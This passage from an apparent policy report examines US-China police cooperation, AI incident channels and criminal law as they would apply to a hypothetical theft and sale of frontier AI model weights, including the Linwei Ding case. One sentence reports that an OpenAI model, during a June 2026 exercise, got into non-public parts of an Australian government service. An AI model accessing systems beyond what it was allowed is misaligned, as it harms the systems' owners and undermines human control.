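Both counts include only intrusions FireEye could see, mostly on its own customers' networks. Its analysts also had to infer who was behind each one from the intruders' tools, targets and working hours. But FireEye sold protection against Chinese hackers, so it had little reason to understate the threat.

FireEye dates the start of the decline to mid-2014, more than a year before Obama and Xi made their promises, with a further drop just before Xi's visit. It attributes the decline partly to Xi, who was centralising the army's hacking units and cracking down on officials who used state resources for their own ends. It also cites researchers' public exposure of Chinese operations, and US indictments of hackers and threats of sanctions. Kevin Mandia, FireEye's chief executive, mentioned China's embarrassment over the exposure and the indictment, according to NDTV's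 *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in the US*.

Another explanation for the fall is that the hackers had become harder to catch. Gady (2016), in *China-U.S. Relations in Cyberspace*, thought they were covering their tracks more carefully and warned that outsiders could hardly verify the reduction. Better concealment probably accounts for some of the fall, but the evidence suggests that much of it was real. Summers said that Chinese commercial hacking stayed high in Europe and rose in Asia, which one would not expect if the hackers had only learned to hide. And in November 2018 Rob Joyce, a senior National Security Agency official, said that attacks had dropped "dramatically" since the agreement, according to Reuters' *Is China violating anti-hacking agreement with the US?* Joyce had no motive to flatter China, since he was accusing it of breaking the agreement at the time.

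The theft never stopped entirely. FireEye found 13 groups still breaking into corporate networks in the United States, Europe and Japan between September 2015 and June 2016. One of them gathered files on navigation software at an American technology company, apparently to steal them. *An Update on U.S.-China Cybersecurity Relations* (Segal, 2017) reports that in November 2017 American participants in an unofficial dialogue warned their Chinese counterparts about "backsliding". By then the targets included technologies with both military and civilian uses, an area the agreement had left vague.

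The United States made its accusations official in March 2018, when President Trump stated in a memorandum (Federal Register, 2018) that China "conducts and supports" intrusions into American companies' networks. He used this finding, among others, to justify tariffs. FreightWaves' *USTR* says the US Trade Representative later reported that the thefts had since become more frequent and more sophisticated. Joyce said in Bloomberg's *China Violating Cyber Agreement With U.S., NSA Official Says* that he had seen China's behaviour "erode in the last year". China's foreign ministry replied that the accusations had no factual basis.

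Segal and Laskai give two possible reasons why the hackers returned. Beijing may never have meant to give up commercial espionage, and may have used the agreement to win diplomatic credit while it moved the work from easily detected army units to more skilful hackers at the Ministry of State Security. Or it may have kept its promise while doing so was useful, until tariffs and restrictions on Chinese technology companies left it with little to lose. The second explanation applies the view of cooperation as a bargain to espionage. Both explanations fit the timing reasonably well, and the public evidence isn't enough to tell which is right.

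Neither is much evidence of what the police did. A government that can order its own hackers to hold back can presumably order its police to arrest private ones, but FireEye did not measure whether China did so. China could also have kept answering requests about fraud and child abuse after 2017 while its intelligence officers stole trade secrets. The two promises were separate, so judging the whole agreement by the number of intrusions tests only one of them.

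### The last meeting and the lapse

The dialogue continued in another form after the change of president. When Trump and Xi first met, at Mar-a-Lago in April 2017, they set up four new dialogues. One was the Law Enforcement and Cybersecurity Dialogue (LECD), which USITO's *First U.S.-China Law Enforcement and Cybersecurity Dialogue Held* describes as a continuation and expansion of the 2015 talks. It met in Washington on 4 October 2017, with Guo again leading the Chinese side.

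Little was lost on paper. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *First U.S.-China Law Enforcement and Cybersecurity Dialogue* (2017), the two sides declared that everything agreed in the three earlier rounds would "remain valid", and they intended to keep the hotline and answer requests for mutual legal assistance in good time. But cybercrime now shared the agenda with drugs, fugitives and deportations. The officials set a firm target of issuing travel documents within 30 days of confirming the identity of a person under a deportation order, so evidently they could agree on a deadline when one side wanted it enough. They set no such target for cybercrime requests, although they had been working on those for two years.

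The ministers also avoided committing to another meeting, saying they hoped to make enough progress "to make possible another Dialogue in 2018". They had already gone from two meetings a year to one.

The 2018 meeting never took place, and neither government appears to have explained why. In 2014, by contrast, China had suspended the earlier working group in open protest. The other new dialogues were also in trouble. By October 2018 each of the four had met only once, and the Trump administration had in effect declared the economic one dead, according to The Diplomat's *Another US-China Dialogue Bites the Dust* (2018). The governments disagreed about who had postponed the Diplomatic and Security Dialogue, the forum for foreign and defence ministers. The Diplomat reported that China had pulled out, but China's foreign ministry said that Washington had asked for the delay, according to Caixin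 Global's *U.S., China Postpone Security Meeting Amid Simmering Trade Tensions* (2018).

Any further explanation of the lapse is inference. The Diplomat called an LECD meeting hard to imagine amid tariffs, American sanctions on a Chinese military department and an arms sale to Taiwan. That hostility must have made a meeting harder to arrange, but it can't be the whole explanation, because both governments could still hold a high-level meeting when they wanted one. *Yang Jiechi and Wei Fenghe Attend the Press Conference* (2018), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, records the second round of the Diplomatic and Security Dialogue in Washington on 9 November, during the same trade war.

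Perhaps the two governments wanted this dialogue less. American officials had concluded that China was stealing trade secrets again, and may have seen little point in reaffirming the promise not to. The broad agenda may also have hurt, since a dispute over deportations or fentanyl could now hold up the talks on cybercrime. Nothing obliged either side to meet, as supporters of a treaty point out, but it is unclear whether an obligation would have helped, because the presidents promised in 2015 to hold two meetings a year and their ministers dropped that promise within 15 months.

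### What would have helped against the broker

If the imagined theft had happened in late 2016, when everything the ministers had agreed on was in place, the FBI would have had several tools relevant to the case.

| Mechanism | Use in the hypothetical theft | Public evidence that it worked |
|---|---|---|
| Guidelines for requests | The FBI knows what Chinese police need before they will look for the broker | Ministers adopted them in 2015; no response times are public |
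| E-mail link | The FBI sends the addresses of servers that hold the files | Over 2,000 incidents by China's count, mostly technical |
| Hotline | An American official goes over the heads of those delaying the request | Launched in 2016; no public example of a criminal case |
| Priority for theft of intellectual property | Chinese police take the case ahead of others | Announced in June 2016; absent from the case list that December |
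| Status Report | Ministers later see who was slow to act | Agreed to continue in 2016; no public copy is known |

The hotline would have mattered most if the broker had given buyers seven days, since an ordinary request could easily go unanswered for that long. But the Chinese official who answered would still have been free to do nothing. The ministers had discussed the 24-hour network for electronic evidence but had not announced that they would use it together, so the FBI had no agreed way to have the broker's connection records saved overnight. They had also published nothing about what Chinese police should do with stolen files after seizing them, which may be the hardest question for model weights.

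The Status Reports could show whether the dialogue worked. If they list the dates of the 19 requests and the date and content of each reply, readers could calculate how long replies took and how often they contained information investigators could use. Records of hotline calls would show whether delayed cases moved after an official complained. A Chinese court judgment against a named hacker, in a case that began with an American request, would be stronger evidence than either. It would be most convincing if it came when the United States was not threatening sanctions, because the arrests of September 2015 came during such a threat.

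## How political disputes closed and reopened the channel, 2022–2026

The arrangements of 2016 would have helped the FBI find the broker only if Chinese police were answering American requests on the day of the theft. For more than 15 months after August 2022, China's declared policy was not to answer them. Parts of the cooperation then resumed, usually soon after the two presidents met. Legal assistance in criminal cases, an important part, had still not publicly resumed by December 2026.

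### The suspension of August 2022

Pelosi landed in Taiwan on 2 August 2022. Three days later, China's foreign ministry listed eight responses in *The Ministry of Foreign Affairs Announces Countermeasures* (2022). It cancelled three sets of military talks and suspended talks on climate change. The other four measures suspended cooperation on the return of illegal immigrants, legal assistance in criminal matters, transnational crime and drugs. These four covered nearly everything the FBI would want after a theft of weights, from an informal question about the broker's identity to a formal request for the broker's records under the MLAA.

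China suspended police cooperation with the United States to protest against a politician's visit. Huang Jin, deputy head of the China Law Society, said that China had thought for a long time about which fields to suspend, according to a China Daily report reprinted in The Herald's *China's counter measures justified, reasonable* (2022). Huang said it chose those where the United States needed more help than it gave, so suspending them would have "a sanction effect". Chen Xiangyang, the director of a Chinese centre for national security studies, added that the United States would suffer more because its drug problem was far worse than China's. Neither was a government spokesman, but a state newspaper is very unlikely to have printed an explanation that embarrassed the ministry.

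By this reasoning, the more the United States needs China's help against a crime, the more China gains by withholding it. That need would be high in a case of stolen weights, since the victim would be American and only Chinese police could arrest the broker.

The suspension also counts against the idea that formal duties last longer than goodwill. Legal assistance was the only one of the four fields with a detailed agreement behind it, and China suspended it along with the rest. Huang argued that the suspended cooperation rested on memorandums, not treaties, which is an odd description of the MLAA, a formal agreement between the two governments. If Chinese officials shared Huang's view, the agreement gave American investigators little protection. A treaty ratified by China's legislature might have been harder to suspend, but nobody has tested that.

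Cooperation had been declining before Pelosi's trip. According to a Brookings analysis, China deliberately withheld help against drugs for more than two years before relenting in late 2023, which would mean the refusal began in 2021 or earlier. A working group on drug intelligence had not met since 2018, and the LECD had lapsed after its only meeting in 2017. Before August 2022, neither government had announced that these channels were closed, so an FBI agent who sent an urgent request in 2021 might have waited several days before realising that no answer was coming.

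### What brought China back in 2023

Chinese officials also had a grievance. China had placed the whole family of fentanyl drugs under control in May 2019. A year later, the United States put the Ministry of Public Security's Institute of Forensic Science, which helps to detect the drugs, on the Entity List, a Commerce Department list of foreign organisations that American companies may not freely supply. The stated reason, unrelated to fentanyl, was the institute's alleged part in human rights abuses against the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority in north-western China.

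Presidents Joe Biden and Xi met in Woodside, California, in November 2023 and agreed to resume working together against drugs. On 16 November, the United States took the institute off the list, explaining that the listing had been "a barrier" to cooperation (Ching, 2023, *US Lifts Sanctions on Chinese Institute to Seek Fentanyl Cooperation*). The rule appeared in the Federal Register the next day (Federal Register, 2023). An American official later testified that China had been "not willing" to help until the institute came off the list (South China Morning Post, *China ‘not willing’ to cooperate on fentanyl crisis*).

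Both governments described this as an exchange. When China's foreign ministry announced in December that the two countries' drug officials were talking regularly again, its spokesperson mentioned the lifted sanctions alongside China's campaign against fentanyl and its ingredients, CGTN (2023) reported. Several House Republicans objected to the bargain, according to Inside U.S. Trade's *Republicans decry trade of entity list removal for China’s help on fentanyl*. They had a point, because the United States had given up a human rights sanction to regain help it used to receive without making a concession.

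China did take some action on drugs. Its narcotics commission sent notices to Chinese pharmaceutical companies even before the summit, and Matthew Axelrod, a Commerce Department official, told Congress that some companies had since stopped operating. A joint working group on drugs started in January 2024, and by July its senior officials were reviewing recent arrests, according to the White House's *Readout of the U.S.-PRC Bilateral Counternarcotics Working Group Senior Official Meeting* (2024). That November the drug intelligence group met in Shanghai for the first time in six years, according to the DEA's *Tenth Bilateral Drug Intelligence Working Group in Shanghai, China* (2024).

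Nearly all of this concerned drugs. Washington had asked for help with fentanyl because the drug was killing tens of thousands of Americans a year, and it made concessions specifically to get that help. The public terms of 2023 did not restore the cybercrime dialogue or, as far as anyone has announced, legal assistance. The same diplomacy also produced a separate dialogue on AI, which American and Chinese officials agreed on in Bangkok in January 2024, at the meeting where they decided to launch the drug group, according to ICAS's *Ties Stabilize While Negative Undercurrents Deepen*. That dialogue led to the fruitless talks in Geneva later that year.

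### Tariffs, summits and police visits

In early 2025 President Trump tried pressure instead. He imposed a 10% tariff on Chinese goods in February, saying that China was letting fentanyl ingredients reach the United States, and doubled it in March. China retaliated with tariffs and export controls. When Trump and Xi met in South Korea in October, China promised to halt the flow of fentanyl ingredients, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025), and the United States cut the fentanyl tariff back to 10%. Washington had again made a concession in return for Chinese police work, this time by removing half of a penalty it had imposed earlier that year.

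Patel flew to Beijing in November 2025 to discuss fentanyl and law enforcement. He was back on 24 July 2026, two months after Trump's visit, and met Wang Xiaohong. Each country had just handed over a fugitive the other wanted.

Wang named drugs, telecom and online fraud, child pornography, money laundering and the pursuit of fugitives as areas for further work, according to Xinhua's *Senior Chinese official meets FBI director* (2026). Patel's list, reported in The Straits Times' *China’s top police chief and FBI director pledge closer law enforcement cooperation* (2026), matched the subjects of the four working groups.

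Neither man mentioned hacking or trade secrets. Ten years earlier, both governments had declared it a priority to fight hacking that steals intellectual property, so the police channel of 2026 is busier than the old dialogue but has less to do with crimes like model theft. Money laundering, which was on Wang's list but not Patel's, may offer a way around this. The broker's customers pay in cryptocurrency, so the FBI could ask Chinese police to trace the payments and tell them later what was sold. But Chinese officers would probably ask what the money was for before they spent much time on the request.

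In its August reply to Patel, reported in China Daily's *China open to law enforcement dialogue and cooperation with US* (2026), the foreign ministry added no crimes to these lists but asked for "respect", a word Chinese officials often use when discussing police work. In 2022 Chen Xiangyang said that the resumption of cooperation would depend on how the United States behaved over Taiwan and whether it respected China's "national dignity". The White House's account of the May summit, *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), bases the relationship on "fairness and reciprocity". Xi used the same phrase to describe police cooperation in Shenzhen in November, but put "respect" before it.

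Compared with the list of August 2022, three of the four suspended fields have plainly returned.

| Field suspended in August 2022 | Public sign of its return | Use against the broker |
|---|---|---|
| Drugs | Working group since January 2024, with arrests that year | None directly |
| Transnational crime | Work on fraud, money laundering and fugitives, including a fraud operation in Dubai | The FBI can ask informally who the broker is |
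| Return of illegal immigrants | Xi praised the results in November 2026 | Little, unless a suspect has fled to the other country |
| Legal assistance in criminal matters | None apparent | Chinese authorities compel records and testimony that American courts can accept |

China has not announced that it has resumed legal assistance. This may mean the suspension still holds, since China did announce the return of drug talks. But its Ministry of Justice could also have quietly started answering requests again, and American prosecutors would have had no reason to publicise it. If the suspension still holds, an American court might have no evidence it could use, even if Chinese police found the broker, gave the FBI a name and seized the files.

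### The AI incident channel

Trump and Xi agreed on a second kind of channel at their Washington summit in September 2026. It differed from the original American proposal earlier that month, which, according to Stan, called for AI laboratories in both countries to "police themselves" by sharing information that would help stop cyberattacks involving AI. Such a link might have helped against the broker, because a Chinese AI company would be an obvious customer for stolen weights and could have reported the offer.

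By 20 September the proposal was for the two governments to warn each other of AI incidents. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Bessent presented it to Chinese officials in Manhattan that day and kept chip export controls out of the discussion. The talks were part of a round of economic and trade consultations (China Daily, *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues*, 2026), so trade negotiators, not police, discussed AI.

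The two governments announced the result on 26 September under different names. The White House called it a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and said the next exchange would take place "by November 2026". China's State Council called it an AI dialogue and said the exchange would take place in November. Both also promised "a bilateral communication channel" for incidents, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The dialogue is a series of meetings about risks and benefits, while the channel is supposed to be used for warnings when something goes wrong between meetings.

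Little else is public. Bessent has been its main American advocate, but neither government has said which office would send or receive an alert. It is unclear which incidents would be serious enough to warrant one, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Public statements also don't explain what a government should do after receiving an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). By contrast, the old cybercrime dialogue had guidelines on what a request should contain.

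Bessent gave the fullest description in a speech in New York on 10 November. He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command of them. He said the purpose was to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" (*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026), but did not list catching criminals as a purpose.

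Trump and Xi then met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for more communication on the security risks of AI, but Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) does not mention the channel. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that the AI agreement Bessent announced afterwards was that humans should always take part in military decisions made with AI. By early December, neither government appears to have reported a separate meeting of the dialogue or said that the channel was working. The Shenzhen meeting may have been the November exchange, or the exchange may be late.

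A notice about stolen weights might be covered, since Bessent has spoken of serious incidents involving either country's models, and the theft of a frontier model is arguably one. But most of the examples that worry officials do not involve theft. During an OpenAI exercise in June 2026, one of the company's models got into non-public parts of an Australian government service for health statistics. Christopher LaRoche wrote in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that if something similar happened in a Chinese ministry's network, Beijing might take it for an American attack. He argued that the two countries still lack shared criteria for when to give notice and a common understanding of how to respond.

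A theft that has not yet led to an attack leaves little to misunderstand. The channel would be more useful at a later stage, when the attempt to contain the theft had failed and a criminal had used the stolen model against, for example, a Chinese bank. Chinese investigators might recognise the model as American and suspect the US government. An earlier notice that criminals had copied the model could prevent a dangerous mistake.

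### An alert and a police request compared

If the channel did accept such a notice on the first of the broker's seven days, a Chinese official would learn that an American model was for sale, possibly in China. Nothing announced so far would oblige that official to reply or tell the police. The officials who handle AI talks have no power to search a flat or order an internet company to keep its records.

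In a police request, FBI agents ask for action from officers who can look up an account, watch a suspect and make an arrest, and who have dealt with the same agents on other cases. The request can also stay fairly quiet, whereas an alert between governments would bring the theft to the attention of people negotiating about chips and tariffs, who might see the missing model as one more thing to bargain over.

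The alert's one real advantage is that it reaches senior politicians directly. If they decide whether Chinese police help, it may achieve more than a request waiting for a police officer to act. The arrests of September 2015 came after high-level political pressure. American officials might therefore do best to start with the police and use the diplomatic line if nothing happens within a day or two. Somebody in Washington would have to coordinate the Treasury and the FBI, and there is no public sign that anyone has this job.

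Either message would have to describe the stolen model without giving away more of it. Kyle Chan of Brookings has suggested that cooperation on AI could start with limited technical information that reveals nothing sensitive. For weights, this could be a hash, a short number calculated from a file. Police could check whether a seized file had the same hash without running the model. This would work only for exact copies, because the hash would no longer match if the broker changed a single weight.

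### A lasting interest or a favour

China openly suspended police cooperation for about 15 of the 59 months from January 2022 to November 2026, so a theft on a random day in that period would have had roughly a one-in-four chance of falling within the suspension. This estimate makes the channel look more available than it was, because 15 months is how long it took to restore work on drugs, and neither side has again included hacking among the crimes it names. China took three days to close the channel and more than a year to start reopening it, so a dispute that broke out during the broker's seven days could stop a search that had begun well.

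Supporters of cooperation can argue that it keeps resuming because both countries need it, and the events of 2026 give them some good evidence. On 16 November the Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. Three days later Xi told Trump that cooperation against drugs, illegal immigration and online fraud had "yielded positive results" and could go deeper. If Beijing withdrew its police after every American affront, it would probably have done so then. The September summit had also gone ahead even though Trump accused China that summer of stealing American voters' data.

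The conditions attached to the cooperation support the less hopeful reading. According to Xinhua, Xi warned at the same meeting in Shenzhen that the United States should "keep doing the right thing" on Taiwan to avoid major setbacks, and Trump said the United States did not support Taiwan independence. The Ministry of Public Security attributes its work with the FBI to the consensus between the two presidents. Cooperation on drugs resumed after American concessions in both 2023 and 2025.

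Both readings are probably partly right. Brookings attributed China's return in 2023 mainly to its wish to stabilise relations, but said American diplomacy also played an important role. A shared interest makes police cooperation worthwhile when politics allows it, but has not been enough to sustain it during political disputes. The shared interest in fighting fraud may be strong enough to keep cooperation going through a moderate dispute, but the interest in investigating the theft of an American model probably is not.

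According to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), Wang Zichen of the Beijing think tank Center for China and Globalization saw the September agreements as an effort to make stability "more durable and institutionalized" and less reliant on the two leaders' friendship. That effort may soon be tested. In September, Trump and Xi extended their trade truce by only two months, and its future now depends on their mid-December meeting in Miami. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) cites analysts who think that the new chip limits, the unfinished tariff deal and political changes in Washington could all strain the relationship. But a quarrel over tariffs would be weak evidence for either reading, since Beijing has already shown that it can keep trade disputes and police work separate.

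Another crisis over Taiwan as serious as that of August 2022 would be a much better test. If Chinese officers kept answering the FBI during it, even slowly, the cooperation would no longer depend on the favour that created it. Short of a crisis, Chinese help would be evidence of this if it came in a case with no Chinese victims, at no special moment in diplomacy, and without an American concession in return. An announcement that legal assistance had resumed would also be some evidence, particularly if it set out how either side could suspend it again. The United States would have to pass the same tests, because Congress could end the visits if it objected to lifting sanctions in return for police work.

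## Whether stealing model weights is a crime in both countries

Chinese officers who want to help the FBI still need a crime to investigate, and dual criminality may require that the broker has broken Chinese law too. Neither country has a statute on stealing AI models, but both punish people who break into computers or steal trade secrets. An outsider who hacks into a laboratory and copies its weights commits a crime in both countries. It is less clear whether someone further from the break-in, such as a buyer who did not know where the files came from, has committed one.

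### The American offences

The simplest charge is unauthorised access to a computer, under section 1030 of Title 18 of the US Code. Prosecutors must show that someone intentionally accessed a computer without permission and obtained information from it, but not that the information was secret. The maximum sentence is five years if the intruder acted for financial gain or the information was worth more than $5,000. The section protects any computer used in American commerce, so it applies wherever the intruder was.

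Section 1030 works less well against insiders. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), a police officer had looked up a number plate in an official database for money. The Supreme Court held that he did not violate section 1030, because he was allowed to use the database, even though he used it for a forbidden purpose. An engineer whose job includes handling a model's weights, and who copies them to sell, may well escape this charge for the same reason.

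Prosecutors would then need to use section 1832, on the theft of trade secrets. Information is a trade secret if its owner has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret and it has economic value because others don't know it. The thief must intend someone other than the owner to profit, and must intend or know that the theft will harm the owner. The U.S. Code's *18 U.S.C. § 1832. Theft of trade secrets* covers people who copy, download or send the secret without permission, and people who buy or possess it knowing it was stolen. The maximum sentence is ten years, and the section sets no minimum value for the secret.

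Economic espionage, under section 1831, carries up to 15 years in prison. It differs from trade secret theft mainly in requiring that the thief intend or know that the theft will benefit a foreign government or a body or agent acting for one, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Stealing Trade Secrets and Economic Espionage* (2014).

Both trade secret offences can apply to conduct abroad if the offender is American or if an act that furthered the offence took place in the United States. Copying files from an American laboratory's servers should meet the second condition for the thieves, and probably for a broker who worked with them. That condition is harder to meet for a buyer who dealt only with the broker, outside the United States, after the theft.

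### The Chinese offences

Article 285 of China's Criminal Law is the closest match to section 1030. It punishes anyone who breaks into a computer system, or uses other technical means, to obtain data stored there, if the circumstances are "serious". The sentence is up to three years in prison, or three to seven years in especially serious cases. A 2011 interpretation by China's highest court and highest prosecutor's office counts a case as serious if the offender gained at least 5,000 yuan (about $700) or caused losses of at least 10,000 yuan. One sale at TeamPCP's asking price of $25,000 would exceed the threshold for gains.

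Under the same interpretation, anyone who knowingly buys or resells the data and makes 5,000 yuan from it can be charged with concealing the proceeds of crime under Article 312. This may be the most useful Chinese provision against the broker, because prosecutors would not need to prove that the weights were a trade secret or that the broker took part in the hacking.

Article 286, which covers damage to computer systems, probably matters less because copying leaves the original files intact. It would apply only if the intruders also did something destructive, such as deleting important data to cover their tracks. It is a much better fit for JADEPUFFER, the group that destroys companies' models.

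Article 219 covers trade secrets, and since 2021 it has listed "electronic intrusion" among the unlawful ways of obtaining them. It also punishes people who disclose or use a secret they obtained unlawfully, or let others use it. Chinese and American law define a trade secret in nearly the same way, as commercially valuable information that the public does not know and the owner has taken steps to protect. The sentence is up to three years, or three to ten in especially serious cases. Unlike section 1832, Article 219 applies only when the circumstances are serious, which usually depends on how much the owner lost or the offender gained.

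Article 219-1, which China added in 2021, punishes anyone who steals, buys or unlawfully provides trade secrets for an organisation or person outside China. The recipient can be an ordinary foreign company, whereas section 1831, the American espionage offence with which it is often compared, requires a link to a foreign government. Article 219-1 does not cover a person who steals an American secret for a recipient inside China. If the broker sold the model to a customer in a third country, the wording might apply, although the legislators were presumably thinking of Chinese secrets leaving the country.

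Chinese courts can try a crime if either the act or its result took place in China, and they can generally try Chinese citizens for crimes committed abroad. They would have jurisdiction over the broker. They might not have jurisdiction over foreign hackers who broke into the American laboratory from a third country, but China could still help with evidence, since dual criminality concerns the type of conduct, not where it happened.

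### The theft act by act

The table applies these offences to the imagined theft.

| Act | United States | China | Weak point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaking in | Section 1030 | Article 285, if the intruder obtains data or takes control of the system | An insider may have had permission to open the files |
| Copying the weights | Sections 1030 and 1832 | Articles 285 and 219 | Trade secret charges require proof that the laboratory protected the files |
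| Offering copies for sale | Section 1832, as possession, attempt or conspiracy | Articles 219 and 312 | The broker may not have the files |
| Buying a copy | Section 1832, if the buyer knows of the theft | Article 219 or 312, if the buyer knows of the theft | The buyer may plausibly deny knowing |
| Hosting a copy | Section 1832, if the host knows what it holds | Article 287-2, on knowingly providing technical support for online crime | Hosting companies seldom know what is on the servers they rent out |
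| Publishing the weights for free | Section 1832, if the publisher means someone to profit | Article 219, as disclosure | People who download the files later may commit no crime |

An advertisement is enough to start an investigation, but it doesn't prove a theft. If the broker has the files, possessing them is already a crime under section 1832, so police don't have to wait for a sale. If the broker doesn't have them, the crime is fraud against the customers, which both countries punish. Either way, Chinese police would have an offence to investigate, and they already work with the FBI on fraud.

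Article 219 expressly covers using a stolen secret, while Section 1832 does not mention use. This difference is unlikely to matter in practice for a customer who runs a stolen model, because the customer can hardly do so without possessing or copying it, and Section 1832 covers both.

American law is weaker than Chinese law against someone who publishes stolen weights for free. Section 1832 requires that the defendant intended someone other than the owner to profit. TeamPCP's threat to publish Mistral's files would probably still meet this requirement, since the group wanted money. It would be harder to convict someone who released a model because they believed everyone should have it, though prosecutors could still charge that person with the break-in, if there was one. China's Article 219 punishes disclosure whether or not anyone profits, provided the owner's losses are large enough.

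### The prosecution of Linwei Ding

No American court appears to have tried anyone for stealing a frontier model's weights. The closest case is that of Linwei Ding, a Chinese software engineer who joined Google in 2019. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California (*Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage*), Ding took documents about Google's AI chips and the software that joins thousands of those chips into a supercomputer for training and running large models.

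Between May 2022 and April 2023 he copied text and diagrams into the notes application on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDF files and uploaded them to a personal account. Prosecutors said this avoided Google's monitoring, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial* (2026). During the same period he looked for work with a Chinese start-up and then founded his own company in China, Zhisuan. He told investors that he was one of ten people in the world who could reproduce Google's AI supercomputers. He also asked a former intern to swipe his badge at Google while he was in China.

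The first indictment, in March 2024, accused Ding of stealing trade secrets. In February 2025 prosecutors added seven counts of economic espionage. A San Francisco jury convicted him in January 2026 on the seven espionage counts and seven counts of trade secret theft.

Ding's lawyers had argued that the documents were not trade secrets. More than 160,000 Google employees could open many of the 105 documents at issue, some of the documents carried no confidentiality notice, and some of the information was in public patents, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026). The jury convicted him anyway. In June, Judge Vince Chhabria refused to acquit him of theft or order a new trial. Chhabria found "overwhelming evidence" that Ding had meant to benefit himself and Zhisuan, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid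 for acquittal, new US trial* (2026).

The espionage counts were weaker. According to Courthouse News, Chhabria had ruled before the trial that a foreign government need not have sponsored the theft. But prosecutors still had to prove that Ding knew or intended that it would benefit the Chinese government. They relied partly on his late 2023 application to a state talent programme in Shanghai, in which he promised to help China reach an international level of computing power. He applied months after the uploads they had charged him over. At a hearing in June, Chhabria said it was "very hard" to infer what Ding intended in April from what he did in September or October, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*.

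On 20 August, Chhabria threw out all seven espionage counts, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). He called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" in the ruling, according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. The decision depended on the difference between a Chinese company and the Chinese state, as The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* explains.

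Ding received a short sentence for the theft convictions. His lawyers asked for three months of home confinement, arguing that Google had suffered no actual loss and that he had not intended to cause any (MLex, 2026, *Ex-Google engineer seeks home confinement in trade secrets case*). Chhabria thought the recommended range of zero to six months was too low for the crime (Rosen, 2026, *Condenan a un exingeniero de Google por robar secretos comerciales*). On 1 September he sentenced Ding to a day less than a year in prison and two years of supervision after release, and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*).

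Both sides have appealed. The Justice Department wants the espionage convictions reinstated, according to ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026). Ding is challenging his conviction for theft, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. In October the State Department imposed sanctions on Zhisuan and four other Chinese companies, including a start-up programme that had invested in Zhisuan. China's commerce ministry called the sanctions "egregious" and said that the country's achievements in AI had nothing to do with stolen trade secrets. It objected this strongly even though an American judge had found too little evidence that Ding meant to help China's government.

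### Where a case about weights could fail

Prosecutors would probably find it easier to prove that closely guarded weights were secret than that Google's documents were, because 160,000 people had access to the documents. Careless security could still harm the case. If thieves found a model by guessing where it was, as outsiders reportedly did with Claude Mythos, defence lawyers would certainly ask whether its owner had taken reasonable precautions.

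Proving secrecy is also risky when the evidence has to go abroad, because the laboratory would need to explain how it protects its models, and other thieves could use that information. An American judge can order the parties to keep such details confidential, but the order would not bind Chinese police. The laboratory could probably disclose much less if the charge were hacking under Article 285.

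Valuing the loss is a more serious problem in China, where the amount can decide whether a trade secret case is a crime at all. After a theft the laboratory still has its model and its customers, so it may have no measurable financial loss. Its lawyers could point to the cost of training, but defence lawyers would reply that the laboratory still has what it paid for. A court could instead estimate what a licence would have cost, but the leading American developers generally sell access to their best models rather than copies, so there is no market price for a copy. The broker's earnings would be easier to prove if police could trace the cryptocurrency.

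Ding's sentence suggests that American courts have the same difficulty, though only after conviction. The Wire China reported that prosecutors offered no evidence that he had passed the secrets to anyone. A broker who sold copies to several customers might face a far longer sentence.

Both countries require proof that a buyer knew about the theft. China's Article 219 also used to cover people who should have known, but legislators removed those words in 2021. A customer who paid in cryptocurrency for an unreleased American model would find it hard to claim ignorance. A later buyer might honestly not know the model was stolen, because the broker could retrain it slightly, rename it and sell it as an improved version of a free Chinese one.

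Publishing the weights does the most damage to a trade secret case. The original thief is still guilty, but once anyone can download the weights they are no longer secret, and people who copy them after that probably do not commit trade secret theft. Copyright may not cover this copying either, because it is unsettled whether numbers that a computer produced in training have a human author. If the broker published the model on the seventh day, police in both countries could lose their strongest charge against everyone who downloaded it afterwards.

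### Distillation and the terms of use

Distillation is much harder to prosecute than copying weights, though American officials often call it theft. On 8 September 2026 the FBI, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published a joint advisory on distillation. They accused Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Z.ai, of extracting abilities from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". The next day Mao Ning, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson, urged the United States to avoid "unfounded accusations or smears" and attributed China's progress to its own efforts, according to the Associated Press' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026).

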